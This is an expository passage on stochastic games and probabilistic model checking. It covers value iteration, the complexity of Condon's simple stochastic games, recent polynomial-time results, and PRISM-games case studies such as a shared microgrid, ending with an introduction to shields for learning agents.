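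In de Alfaro's example, each player chooses a bit. If the bits match, the game moves to a goal state and stays there; otherwise the players try again. No fixed sequence of bits guarantees that Max will reach the goal, because Min might always choose the opposite bit. If Max tosses a fair coin each time, every attempt succeeds with probability ½ whatever Min does. The value x before an attempt satisfies x = ½ + ½x, and iterating this equation from 0 gives the approximations 0, ½, ¾, 7/8, …, which converge to 1.

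With pre in place of ○, the formulas for safety, reaching a goal and recurrence keep their form and meaning. Formulas with longer alternations of μ and ν cover all *ω-regular* properties, a large class that includes most requirements engineers write in temporal logic. In each case the formula gives the greatest probability with which Max can guarantee the property, and Min can guarantee the opposite property with 1 minus that probability. The true-or-false version of the logic lacks this symmetry. In the matching game, for example, Max cannot guarantee reaching the goal on every play, and Min cannot guarantee avoiding it on every play.

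De Alfaro also points out a weakness of all these values. A system that reaches its goal has value 1 even if getting there takes far longer than anybody will use the system. The remedy is to multiply pre by a discount factor α in the formula for reaching a goal, so that success after k steps is worth αᵏ. With α = 0.99, reaching the goal after 10 steps is worth 0.90, and after 500 steps less than 0.01. The discounted value of the matching game is α/(2 − α), which is about 0.98 for the same α, because Max rarely has to wait long.

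## Simple stochastic games and the cost of computing their values

The investor's table came from applying one equation repeatedly until the numbers settled. The simplest game with chance and both players is the easiest one in which to study how long this takes and how to tell whether the numbers have really settled. Anne Condon analysed this game, called a *simple stochastic game*, in 1992. It is a finite graph with two final vertices, the target and the sink. Every other vertex belongs to Max, Min or chance and has two outgoing edges. Max and Min pick an edge at their own vertices, and a fair coin picks one at a chance vertex. Max wants to reach the target, and endless play counts as failure. The value of a vertex is the greatest probability of reaching the target that Max can guarantee from there.

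Fair coin tosses can produce other probabilities. To move to X with probability 1/3 and to Y with probability 2/3, toss a coin and go to Y on heads. On tails, toss again, then go to X on heads or start over on tails.

### A game with five vertices

The *value operator* F takes a list of numbers, one for each vertex, and returns a new list. Each new number is the maximum of the two successors' numbers at Max's vertices, the minimum at Min's vertices and the average at chance vertices. F always assigns 1 to the target and 0 to the sink. The values of the game are the least fixed point of F, which is also the meaning of the qMμ formula for reaching a goal.

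Consider a game with these vertices:

- A belongs to Max, who goes to C or E;
- B belongs to Min, who goes to A or D;
- C is a coin leading to the target or B;
- D is a coin leading to A or the sink;
- E is a coin leading to the target or the sink.

Starting from 0 everywhere, repeated application of F gives these numbers. E has 0.5 from the first round on.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
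| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.656 | 0.313 | 0.656 | 0.313 |
| 14 | 0.664 | 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.328 |

Until round 5, C looks no better to Max than the plain coin toss at E. After that, Max prefers C, Min prefers D, and the error at A falls by a factor of four every four rounds. With these choices fixed, the values satisfy A = C = ½ + ½B and B = D = ½A, so A = 2/3 and B = 1/3.

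### When is it safe to stop?

A common rule is to stop once no value changes by more than, say, one in a million, but the values can still be far from correct at that point. Suppose a game requires 20 heads in a row, any tails sends play back to the start, and after the 20th head one more coin decides between target and sink. The 20 heads come eventually, so the start has value ½. When iteration begins from 0, the final coin gets value ½ in round 1, the coin before it gets ¼ in round 2, the one before that gets ⅛ in round 3, and so on back towards the start. In round 20 the only change is 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million, so the calculation stops while the start still has value 0.

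An upper bound would reveal the error. Iterating from 0 gives lower bounds, as it did for loops, and because F is monotone, iterating from 1 gives upper bounds. In the five-vertex game, 14 rounds from above give an upper bound of 0.672 for A, so its value lies between 0.664 and 0.672. An analyst can stop as soon as the two bounds are close enough.

Iteration from above works if every play ends with probability 1. It fails in the waiting game, where Max can loop or leave for a coin flip that he wins with probability ½. Every number from ½ to 1 solves x = max(x, ½), so the iteration starts at 1 and stays there, although the value is ½.

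*Bounded value iteration* corrects the upper bound. It searches the graph for sets of vertices in which the players could keep the play forever, with no coin toss able to move it out. If Min stays in such a set, Max gains nothing by staying too, so no vertex in the set can have a higher value than Max's best exit. The algorithm therefore lowers the upper bound of each vertex in the set to that of the best exit. At the waiting vertex, the only exit is the coin, so the bound drops immediately from 1 to ½.

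If only Max makes choices, the algorithm can merge each of these sets into a single vertex before it starts. With two players, that would be a mistake, because vertices in the same set can have different values. Suppose Max can choose at P between a bet worth 0.4 and moving to Q, and at R between a bet worth 0.9 and moving to Q. At Q, Min chooses whether to move to P or R. Play can stay among these three vertices forever, but Min always picks P, so P and Q have value 0.4 and R has value 0.9. Lowering every upper bound to the value of the best exit gives 0.9 for all three, and further iteration never lowers the bounds for P and Q.

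The lower bounds are already 0.4 at P and 0.9 at R, which suggests that Min will choose P. If we drop the edge from Q to R, the remaining loop between P and Q has only one exit, with value 0.4, and the upper bounds fall to the correct values. In a larger game the first guess about Min's choices may be wrong, so the algorithm revises it as the lower bounds improve.

All this makes the answer trustworthy, but computing it is still slow. The game with 20 heads takes millions of rounds, and each additional coin in the row doubles that number.

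### Why one player is easier

When only Max and chance move, a *linear program* finds the values by minimizing the sum of one unknown per vertex, subject to linear inequalities. At Max's vertices, the unknown must be at least as large as the unknown at each successor. At chance vertices, it must be at least the average of the successors' unknowns. By Park induction, any nonnegative solution is an upper bound on the values. The values also satisfy the inequalities, so they are the such solution with the smallest sum. Ye (2023) traces this formulation to three papers of 1960 and notes that the ellipsoid and interior-point methods solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time is at most a fixed power of the input length.

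The length of the input includes the digits of the probabilities. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method needs more arithmetic operations when the numbers have more digits. An OpenAI manuscript of 24 November 2026 gives a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of operations depends only on how many numbers are in the input. One-player games can be solved as linear programs, so the same guarantee applies to them.

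If only Min and chance move, the program instead maximizes the sum, and the successors' values bound each unknown from above. The analyst first has to find every vertex from which Min can avoid the target with certainty, which takes only a graph search, and set its value to 0. Without this step, if Min can either stay at a vertex or leave for a coin toss worth ½, the program would return ½ for that vertex, although its value is 0 because Min can stay there forever.

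Neither program works when the game has both players. Requiring v to be at least the larger of u and w gives two linear inequalities. At Min's vertices, though, v must be at least the smaller of u and w, so only one of the two inequalities has to hold, and the solutions no longer form a convex set. For example, v = 0 is allowed when (u, w) is (0, 1) or (1, 0), but at the midpoint (½, ½), v must be at least ½. Maximizing instead of minimizing moves the problem to Max's vertices, where v must be at most the larger of u and w. The median game has the same mixture of maxima and minima, which no single set of distributions could describe.

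A change of variables can make the constraints at all three kinds of vertex convex. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, reduce simple stochastic games to programs whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. The idea is to replace each number x by tˣ for some enormous t. The maximum of two numbers then becomes almost the same as a sum, because the larger power of t is so much bigger than the smaller one. An average becomes a geometric mean, and the condition v² ≤ uw (with u, v and w nonnegative) is a constraint on a 2 × 2 matrix. A minimum becomes two ordinary inequalities. But t has to be so large that writing it out takes exponentially many digits. The reduction still takes polynomial time, because a short chain of squarings can describe such a number, but this doesn't mean that the resulting program can be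 solved in polynomial time.

### Checking a guess

A proposed strategy is easy to check, even though finding a good one may be hard. Once a memoryless strategy for Max is fixed, only Min and chance are left, so a linear program can compute exactly what the strategy guarantees. In the five-vertex game, for example, the strategy "go to C" proves that A is worth at least 0.6, because it guarantees Max 2/3 even against Min's best reply.

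Suppose someone else claims that A is worth at least 0.7. Min's strategy "go to D" refutes this claim. The remaining inequalities include A ≥ C, C ≥ ½ + ½B, B ≥ D and D ≥ ½A, and their smallest solution has A = 2/3, which is less than 0.7. A bad strategy for Min, such as going back to A from B, would not refute the claim, because Max can then keep returning to C until the coin leads to the target.

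So the question "is the value at least c?" has short evidence for whichever answer is correct. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, and coNP is the corresponding class for no-answers. For Condon's game, this question is in both classes. If it were also NP-hard, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. By contrast, adding angelic choice did make the search for linear ranking certificates NP-hard, as described in the guessing-program section.

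Being able to check a solution easily doesn't by itself give a fast way to find one. If Max controls 30 vertices, it has over a billion memoryless strategies. A natural improvement on trying them all is to start from any strategy, compute Min's best reply, and switch Max's choices wherever another successor has a higher value. Ye describes the one-player version of this method as remarkably successful in practice, despite an exponential worst-case bound.

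### Other games in disguise

Richer games are no harder to solve than Condon's, up to a polynomial factor, even though Condon's game has only one goal and no nested fixed points. One richer game is the *stochastic parity game*, in which every vertex has a whole-number priority and Max wins an endless play if the largest priority that recurs forever is even. Nested fixed points translate into priorities, even for ν and odd for μ.

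A direct reduction from a parity game to a simple stochastic game adds a small probability of ending the play at each vertex. A play that ends at a vertex of even priority goes to the target, and one that ends at a vertex of odd priority goes to the sink. The ending probability is much larger for higher priorities. Suppose every tenth vertex in a play has priority 2 and the rest have priority 1, with ending probabilities of 0.01 and 0.00001 respectively. In each cycle of ten steps, the play reaches the target with probability about 0.01 and the sink with probability about 0.00009, so it ends in the target about 99.1% of the time, while the correct answer for the parity game is 100%.

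We can make the error as small as we like by choosing smaller ending probabilities with larger ratios between them. Smaller probabilities also give play enough time to settle into its long-run pattern before it ends. The value of a game with n vertices is a fraction whose denominator has a limited number of digits, so a good enough approximation can be rounded to the exact value. The ending probabilities may be exponentially small, but writing them down takes only polynomially many digits.

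In a *mean-payoff game*, every move earns a reward and Max tries to maximize the average reward per step. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) point out in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that reaching a target is a special case. If the target has a loop with reward 1 and every other move has reward 0, the long-run average is 1 for plays that reach the target and 0 for all others.

The opposite direction uses discounting. As in the investor's logic, a discount factor β is equivalent to ending the play with probability 1 − β at each step. When the play ends, it goes to the target with a probability equal to the current reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The result is a simple stochastic game, except that coin gadgets are needed to produce these probabilities.

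The discount factor β has to be close enough to 1 that discounting does not change the best strategy. Suppose Max can enter a loop that yields 1 per step immediately, or take ten steps with payoff 0 to reach a loop that yields 1.1 per step. The second loop has the higher average, but with β = 0.9 its discounted value is only 0.38 times the first loop's. Max prefers it only when β exceeds about 0.9905. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier result that β may have to be exponentially close to 1 even with one player and a single chance vertex. They also credit Andersson and Miltersen with proving in 2009 that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of simple, discounted and mean-payoff stochastic games gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the other two.

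### A cube that shrinks around the answer

For decades the fastest general algorithms for these games took exponential or subexponential time. The subexponential ones were randomized and took roughly 2 to the power √n log n steps for a game with n vertices. According to *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), a recent method for computing fixed points led to the first deterministic algorithm for simple stochastic games whose running time has an exponent of order √n.

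*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) brought the time down to *quasipolynomial*, which means 2 to the power of some fixed power of log n. The algorithm only evaluates a function at points it chooses, without using the graph. It relies on the function being a *contraction*, which brings any two points closer by at least a fixed percentage. Distance here is the largest difference in any coordinate.

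The value operator F never moves two points further apart, but it may leave their distance unchanged. Multiplying F by 1 − δ, as if each step had probability δ of falling into the sink, makes it a contraction and removes the spurious fixed points. The waiting vertex's equation becomes x = (1 − δ) max(x, ½), whose only solution is ½(1 − δ). An exponentially small δ changes the values too little to affect the rounding. Plain iteration may then need about 1/δ rounds, whereas Soleymani and Farina's running time depends on the number of digits of δ.

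The search starts with the cube in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. In each round, it moves one of the two opposite faces in every coordinate inward by an eighth of the side length. The fixed point cannot be that close to both faces, so at least one can move without excluding it. After 104 rounds the sides are shorter than one millionth.

In one dimension, one can find the safe face by evaluating F at the centre and seeing whether the coordinate goes up or down, as in ordinary bisection. With more coordinates, applying this test to each one can pick the wrong face. Suppose that X leads to Y with probability 0.98 and otherwise to the sink, and that Y is worth 0.99. X is then worth about 0.97. At the centre, where both coordinates are 0.5, F gives 0.49 for X. Because this is a decrease, the test would cut off the top eighth, which contains the true value.

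Only the coordinate farthest from its true value is guaranteed to move in the right direction. If that distance is r, a contraction gives a point whose coordinates are all less than r from their true values, so the farthest coordinate must have moved toward its true value. In the example, that coordinate is Y, which is 0.49 from its true value, while X is 0.47 away.

We can get the correct direction for X by shifting the box. If the interval for Y runs from 0.1 to 1.1 (F treats any number above 1 as 1), the centre has 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, so X is now the farther of the two. F gives 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588 for X, which is above 0.5, so the direction is correctly upwards.

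Soleymani and Farina turn such queries into labels for the faces. Each label records whether the fixed point seems far from or close to that face. A single query guarantees correct labels only for faces whose distance from the fixed point is almost exactly the largest or the smallest, and they call this a *thin* labelling. If the box has sides of different lengths, its centre may not be a suitable query point. The algorithm then splits the coordinates into those with sides shorter than the median and those with sides longer, so each group contains at most half the coordinates. It solves a smaller problem for each group, holding the other coordinates at the centre.

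The algorithm takes majority votes over many thin labellings, because shifting faces by tiny steps until all the faces that matter are labelled could take exponentially many queries. The voting follows AdaBoost, a method from machine learning. AdaBoost turns a classifier that is right on three quarters of the weighted examples into one that is right on all of them, by giving more weight to the examples it has got wrong. A total starts at the number of examples, and with suitable weights each vote multiplies it by at most about 0.866. Once the total is below 1, the majority is right on every example. For 40 examples, such as the 40 faces of a cube with 20 coordinates, 26 votes are enough.

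Ordinary boosting knows the right answers in advance, and here they are unknown. Soleymani and Farina therefore keep only an upper bound on the total weight. Recursive calls with shifted faces either settle a label directly or ensure that the wrong votes have at most a quarter of that bound. The whole algorithm takes time at most

(log(1/(γε)))^(C log² d),

where d is the number of coordinates, ε the accuracy, γ the contraction's gap (here δ) and C a constant. When the accuracy needs polynomially many digits, the exponent in the running time grows like log³ d, compared with √d log² d for the previous method. At a million coordinates, with constants left out and logarithms to base 2, that is a fall from about 400,000 to 8,000. The gain is in theory, since 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps are as far out of reach as 2⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

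The result extends to stochastic parity, mean-payoff and discounted games because these reduce to Condon's simple stochastic games. It also gives approximate values for Shapley's discounted games with simultaneous moves, since their value operator is also a contraction.

OpenAI released its own quasipolynomial algorithms in the same month. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists them as one family covering mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Lu and colleagues, the manuscript on stochastic mean-payoff games gives an algorithm that finds every vertex with a value of at least 0 in 2^(O(log² L)) steps, where L is the input length. The algorithm also works for any other threshold c, because subtracting c from every reward lowers every value by c. Soleymani and Farina note that OpenAI's algorithms use the monotonicity of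 the value operator, which their own algorithm does not need.

### Polynomial time

Quasipolynomial time was the best known bound for only a few weeks. Lu and colleagues take a search procedure from OpenAI's linear-programming manuscript of 24 November and adapt it to fixed points. They prove that, for any function that never moves points further apart, the adapted procedure finds a point that the function moves by at most 2⁻q, in time polynomial in q and the number of coordinates.

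The procedure works with the same kind of unreliable answers as the labelling step. It proposes a point and receives a direction for each coordinate, but only the direction for the coordinate farthest from the fixed point has to be correct. To choose its proposals, it keeps a weighted collection of "experts", each of which is a guess about a handful of coordinates. Each proposal minimizes the weighted total of the experts' expected gains, and experts whose guesses agree with the directions received gain weight. If the final proposal were wrong, the experts with correct guesses would have more weight than the whole collection, which is impossible. There are far too many experts to list, but those with similar guesses always have the same weight, so the procedure can handle them in groups.

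This is what was missing for simple stochastic games. In a game with n vertices, the values are fractions with denominators of at most 4ⁿ, so two different values are at least 16⁻ⁿ apart. Finding the exact values therefore requires accuracy to a number of digits proportional to n, plus the digits of δ, and both are polynomial. Soleymani and Farina had already observed that a polynomial-time method for such fixed points would settle the complexity of Condon's game and of stochastic parity and mean-payoff games. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 28 November 2026) lists, among the month's results, a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

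Simple stochastic games are thus in the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. Older papers and textbooks that describe this as an open question, or that name exponential or subexponential algorithms as the best available, are out of date.

The main theorem of Lu and colleagues establishes a stronger property, giving a strongly polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games with a fixed number k of chance vertices. The algorithm removes one chance vertex at a time by turning it into a final vertex with an unknown payoff x. The same step works in the five-vertex game. If C is a final vertex with payoff x, then A is worth max(½, x) and B is worth half of that. Putting C's coin back would make C worth ½ + ¼ max(½, x). This value is 0.125 above x when x = 0.5 and 0.1 below x when x = 0.8. It equals x only at x = 2/3.

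The algorithm runs the solver for the smaller game with x left as a symbol, instead of searching for x numerically. Whenever the solver compares two expressions containing x, the algorithm solves the smaller game once with a trial number in place of x to see which is larger. Each removal therefore roughly squares the running time, and the total running time is N^(O(2ᵏ)) for a game of size N. This is polynomial when k is fixed, but it grows extremely fast with k.

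Neither result offers a practical method so far. The bound on the number of proposals in the fixed-point search grows like the 60th power of the number of coordinates, so for games with a few hundred vertices it would be quicker to try all of Max's strategies. Much faster algorithms exist for games with few coins. Lu and colleagues cite one by Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen for simple stochastic games with k fair coins and n vertices, which takes on the order of k2ᵏ(k log k + n) steps. With 10 coins and 1,000 vertices, that is about ten million steps, up to a constant factor.

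## A power microgrid: choosing sides in a model checker

A *model checker* is a program that examines every state of a model and calculates whether, or with what probability, a stated property holds. PRISM-games is a model checker for stochastic games that uses value iteration. It takes about two seconds to solve an investor's game like McIver and Morgan's, for which Norman needed separate software. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues used PRISM-games to check whether neighbours who share a power supply have a reason to keep to an agreement. To do this, they had to decide which households to count as helpful and which as hostile.

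### Sharing a power supply

A *microgrid* is a neighbourhood that meets its own demand for electricity from local sources such as wind and sun. It works badly if everybody uses power at once. In 2011, Hildmann and Saffre proposed a protocol to spread the demand. In each time step, a distribution manager contacts one household at random. If the household has nothing running, it may produce a load, which takes between one and four steps to run. The price of running a load for one step is the number of loads then running, so n loads together cost n². A household starts its load if the price is below an agreed limit. Above the limit, it starts the load only with an agreed probability.

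In the three-household model on PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* page, this probability is 0.8. The limit is so low that a household has to toss the biased coin whenever any other load is running. If the household loses the toss, the model drops the load instead of postponing it.

Demand is random and follows a daily curve. The model covers three days of 16 steps each. When the manager contacts an idle household, the household produces a load with a probability ranging from 0.27 at night to 0.91 in the evening. In each step, a household with a running load earns 1/n, where n is the number of loads running, so a household earns most when its load is the only one running.

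The model has 5,302 states with two households and 6,241,312 with seven. Building the largest model and answering one query took about 16 minutes on a PC with 32 GB of memory. Chen and colleagues could not analyse more than seven households.

### Asking what a coalition can guarantee

Chen and colleagues state their questions in a logic, *rPATL*, in which the analyst names a coalition of players. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [ψ] holds if the players in C have strategies that make ψ happen with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other players do. To check it, the tool merges the players in C into Max and the rest into Min, which leaves an ordinary two-player game. All the choices are angelic if C contains every player and demonic if C is empty. If C cannot guarantee ψ with probability at least 0.95, the players outside C can together keep its probability below 0.95.

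The logic can also ask for a number. This query from the study concerns households 1 and 2:

`<<p1,p2>> R{"value12"}max=? [F time=max_time]`

The coalition is in the double angle brackets. R{"value12"} selects the reward to add up, max=? makes the model checker compute the largest expected total that the coalition can guarantee, and the last part stops the count at the end of the third day. Chen and colleagues divide the answer by the number of households in the coalition.

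A query of this kind must also specify the value of a play that never reaches its end point. In rPATL, this value can be zero, infinity, or the total reward earned during the play. The choice can affect what kind of strategy Max needs. In an example from the paper, Max earns 1 on each visit to a state and can then stop or go on, but going on ends in a trap with probability 0.1. If rewards earned before the trap still count, Max should always go on and expects to earn 10. If a trapped play is worth zero, the best plan is to go on eight times and then stop, which is worth 9 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 3.87. Without memory, Max cannot keep track of the number of visits, and gets at most 2.78 by stopping with probability 1/9 on each visit. In the microgrid, every play reaches the third evening, so all three options give the same result.

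### Moving households to the other side

Chen and colleagues first let all households follow the protocol. They then allowed households to ignore the price limit and varied the size of the coalition. The "before" column below shows the output PRISM (2011) published for six households. The "after" column, also from PRISM, is for a repaired protocol.

| Households in the coalition | Guaranteed value per household, before | After |
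|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.46 | 6.02 |
| 2 | 8.19 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 7.94 | 6.63 |
| 4 | 7.72 | 6.89 |
| 5 | 7.53 | 7.12 |

Before the repair, a coalition of all six guarantees only 7.38 each. PRISM gives the same pattern for a network of four households, from 11.79 for one household acting alone down to 10.40 each for all four. Chen and colleagues call this a "highly undesired weakness", because individuals and small groups can guarantee more per household than any larger group can.

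However, the decline comes from how the model scores a coalition. The paper defines a coalition's reward as the sum of its members' values. The published code instead gives the coalition 1/n once per step if any member has a load running. If only two loads are running and they belong to two members of the coalition, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, but the code gives the coalition ½.

Under the paper's definition, the value per household could not fall as the coalition grows. One household can guarantee itself 8.46 whatever the other five do. If all six play that way at once, each gets at least 8.46, so their total is at least 50.8, but the published total is 44.3. The first column compares one household's own earnings with a score that penalises larger coalitions when their members' loads overlap, so it doesn't show that households lose by cooperating.

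The protocol's rules create an incentive problem. A household earns nothing from a load it drops. If it runs the load at the same time as a neighbour's, it earns ½ per step, and the neighbour's value falls from 1 to ½. A household therefore tends to gain by skipping the coin toss.

The repair lets the manager cancel one running load per step whenever the cost exceeds the limit. A single household that ignores the limit can then guarantee 6.02 instead of 8.46. Larger coalitions also do better than smaller ones. In a network of five households, PRISM computes 6.96 for one household and 8.52 each for all five. Chen and colleagues conclude that full cooperation is now the best option.

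Besides the manager's new power, the table's two columns differ in how households outside the coalition behave. According to PRISM's notes on the model files, they choose freely in the "before" models but follow the protocol in the "after" models. Šimaitis (2013) confirms this in his thesis, *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, which has the same title as the paper. Tying the outsiders to the protocol can only help the coalition, so the fall from 8.46 to 6.02 understates the effect of the repair, if anything. The rise with coalition size doesn't depend on the scoring either, since the sum would give larger coalitions at least as much as the code does and leave a single household's figure unchanged.

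Before the repair, the manager had nothing to decide, but now it chooses which load to cancel. Because it belongs to no coalition, the tool models it as an opponent that always cancels the load whose loss hurts the coalition most. A real manager would probably do less harm, so 6.02 is a cautious estimate of what a household that breaks the agreement can expect.

### Faulty sensors and a dishonest customer

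Moving a player from Min's side to Max's never lowers the value as long as the payoff stays the same, because the old coalition's strategy already works whatever the new member does. Chen and colleagues' second case study illustrates this. Three to five sensors have to agree on the best of three targets, and the analyst puts the faulty sensors on the opposing side. When the goal is for all sensors to settle on the best target within ten steps with probability above 0.9, larger coalitions recover faster from a bad start. When the goal is instead for the coalition to keep its own energy use below a limit, a coalition of one does best. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that small coalitions can use resources more efficiently, but the payoff changes with the coalition, because a larger one has to count the energy of more sensors.

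These results also assume that the working sensors can identify the faulty ones. Real sensors may not be able to, so the figures are upper bounds on what they can achieve.

An analyst can also put an attacker on Max's side to find the worst thing it can do. Šimaitis studied a network in which three providers sell services to a customer. Each provider rates its trust in the customer from 0 to 10 and serves the customer if the rating is at least 5. The rating is a weighted average of the provider's own experience and the other providers' recommendations. Šimaitis looked for the largest number of unpaid services the customer could obtain. When experience and recommendations have equal weight, the customer can pay for a fixed number of services and then get as many free ones as it likes. If the other providers trust the customer fully, their recommendations contribute ½ × 10 = 5, so a provider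 keeps serving a customer who never pays it. With a weight of 0.8 on the provider's own experience, recommendations contribute at most 2, and this attack fails.

### When both players move at once

In the microgrid, the manager contacts households one by one, so only one at a time has a choice. In many systems the players act simultaneously, and a turn-based model has to put their moves in some order. *Matching pennies* is the guessing program played as a game. Max and Min each show one side of a coin, and Max gets 1 if the sides match and 0 if they differ.

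| Order of moves | Value for Max |
|---|---|
| Max shows first | 0, because Min shows the other side |
| Both show at once, after choosing at random in secret | ½ |
| Max shows second | 1, because Max copies Min |

To get the middle value, suppose Max shows heads with probability p. Max then wins with probability p if Min shows heads and 1 − p if Min shows tails. The smaller of these probabilities is largest at p = ½, where both are ½. Min can keep Max's chance of winning to ½ by also showing heads with probability ½.

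For a guarantee for Max, the safe choice is to have Max move first. This gives Min information that the real opponent lacks, so the computed value is never higher than the true value. Having Max move second gives an upper bound. Both bounds also hold when simultaneous moves occur many times in a longer game, because lowering the value at one point never raises the value at an earlier one.

The safe bound may be of little use. In de Alfaro's repeated version of this game, it is 0, although Max can reach the goal with probability 1. The upper bound can be closer to the true value. If a match on heads scores 1 and a match on tails scores ¼, Max can still guarantee only 0 by moving first, and ¼ by moving second. When the moves are secret, Max does best by showing heads with probability 1/5, which guarantees 0.2.

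Chen and colleagues used a version of the tool that rejected models with simultaneous decisions. In 2020, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added support for them in *PRISM-games 3.0*. PRISM's examples include rock-paper-scissors, for which the tool computes and draws an optimal strategy.

Simultaneous moves also complicate coalitions. Suppose two team members and Min each show a coin, and the team wins if all three match. The members win with probability ½ if they can share one secret coin toss, but the best they can guarantee is ½ × ½ = ¼ if they have to toss separately. Merging a coalition into a single player assumes a shared toss, and so overstates what members without a private channel can do. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies games with this kind of distributed randomness and provides an implementation that builds on PRISM-games.

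### Who picks an uncertain probability?

The microgrid's demand curve is an estimate, but the model treats its probabilities as exact. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (Castro and D'Argenio, 2025) lets the analyst give linear inequalities instead, such as "between 0.2 and 0.5" or "at least twice as likely as". The distributions that satisfy the inequalities form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. One player picks a distribution from this region, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution.

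By default, the player who owns the current state makes this choice, so the uncertainty works in that player's favour. For a worst-case analysis, the modeller splits the move in two. The owner first chooses an action, then the opponent picks the probabilities in a new state. In Castro and D'Argenio's example, one robot tries to cross a field and another tries to catch it. Mud and slopes can make either robot slide off course. The pursuer picks the probabilities for both robots, so the first robot's strategy has to work whatever those probabilities are.

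The choice can make a large difference. Suppose an action leads to payoffs of 0, 0.5 and 1, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. If the opponent picks the probabilities, the worst payoff has probability 0.5, the middle one 0.3 and the best one 0.2, so the expected payoff is 0.35. If the owner picks them, the expected payoff is 0.65.

Both picks lie at corners of the polytope. The distributions in between never change a minimum or a maximum, as with the nearly fair coin, so the players need only choose among finitely many corners, and the game becomes an ordinary stochastic game. Castro and D'Argenio use this reduction to prove that polytopal games are *determined*, meaning that the maximin equals the minimax, and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies that need no coin tosses. The results hold for reaching a goal and for total, discounted and average rewards. The number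 of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states, although Castro and D'Argenio describe the effect as mild in practice.

Because memoryless strategies are enough, an unknown probability that stays fixed gives the same worst case as one that the opponent changes on every visit. But each state has its own polytope, so the model cannot express that two states share one unknown. Suppose a coin is tossed twice and must land heads and then tails, and its probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If that probability is the same for both tosses, the chance of success is at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. An opponent who picks it separately for each toss can choose 0.4 and then 0.6, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, a safe but pessimistic lower bound.

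*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) combines uncertain probabilities with simultaneous moves. Its software extends PRISM-games to models in which each transition probability lies in an interval.

### An environment that is neither hostile nor helpful

A robot waits at a door that its environment can open. If the analysis treats the environment as hostile, the door stays shut forever and the robot can achieve nothing. A *fairness assumption* rules out this behaviour without making the environment helpful. *Fair Quantitative Games* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the analyst marks some of a player's moves as fair. If play returns to a state with a fair move infinitely often, the player must make that move infinitely often. The paper's games have no chance moves.

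Suppose the robot earns nothing while it waits and 1 per step once it is through the door. Against a hostile environment, its long-run average is 0. If opening the door is a fair move, the environment has to open it eventually, so the average is 1. But fairness doesn't set a deadline for opening the door or a minimum rate at which it must open. If the robot instead earns 1 for each passage and then has to wait at the door again, the environment can make each wait longer than the last, so the average is still 0.

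Anand and colleagues prove that games about long-run averages remain determined under these assumptions, whichever player has to be fair. They replace each state that has fair moves with a small piece of ordinary graph, which produces an ordinary mean-payoff game only a constant factor larger than the original. They solve this game in time polynomial in the number of states and moves and in the largest gain or loss per step.

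Determinacy can fail when the robot has a battery. In an *energy game*, the controller wins if some initial charge is enough to keep the battery from ever running out. Suppose waiting at the door uses one unit of charge per step and the robot needs no energy after going through. No initial charge is enough, because the environment can always keep the door shut for longer than the charge lasts. But the environment has no winning strategy either. Any fair strategy opens the door after some number of steps, and a robot with at least that much charge survives. Anand and colleagues show that energy games can lose determinacy when the environment has to be fair, but not when the controller does.

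Real neighbours in a microgrid are more likely to have goals of their own than to follow a fairness rule. Suppose two households can each run a load now or later. If they choose different times, each earns 1, and if they choose the same time, each earns ½. A household that treats its neighbour as hostile can guarantee an average of ¾ by choosing at random in secret. If both care only about their own earnings, one running now and the other later is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can gain by changing its choice alone. PRISM-games 3.0 can analyse such equilibria for players with distinct objectives. The equilibrium value of 1 is weaker than a guarantee because it depends on the neighbour's choice. The game also has a second equilibrium with the times swapped, and if each household follows a different one, they may choose the same time and earn only ½ each.

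A single player can have several goals too. Version 2.0 of the tool, which PRISM announced in October 2015, added strategies for multiple objectives. Šimaitis shows that such games may have no optimal strategies and may not be determined. For example, suppose a play can end in A or B, and Max must make the probability of each at least ½. Max can go to A or pass the move to Min, who can go to B or toss a fair coin between A and B. If Min always goes to B, Max must go to A half the time. If Min always tosses the coin, Max must always pass. No single strategy works against both, so Max cannot guarantee the two probabilities. But Min cannot prevent them either, because for every strategy that Min commits to, Max has a reply that makes both exactly ½.

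## A safety filter around a learning agent

A *shield* sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks any action that is too risky according to a model. The agent picks freely among the rest. To work out what this guarantees, we let Max decide which actions to permit and let Min choose the agent's action from among them. The two players therefore split the choices of a single system, whereas each household in the microgrid belonged wholly to one player.

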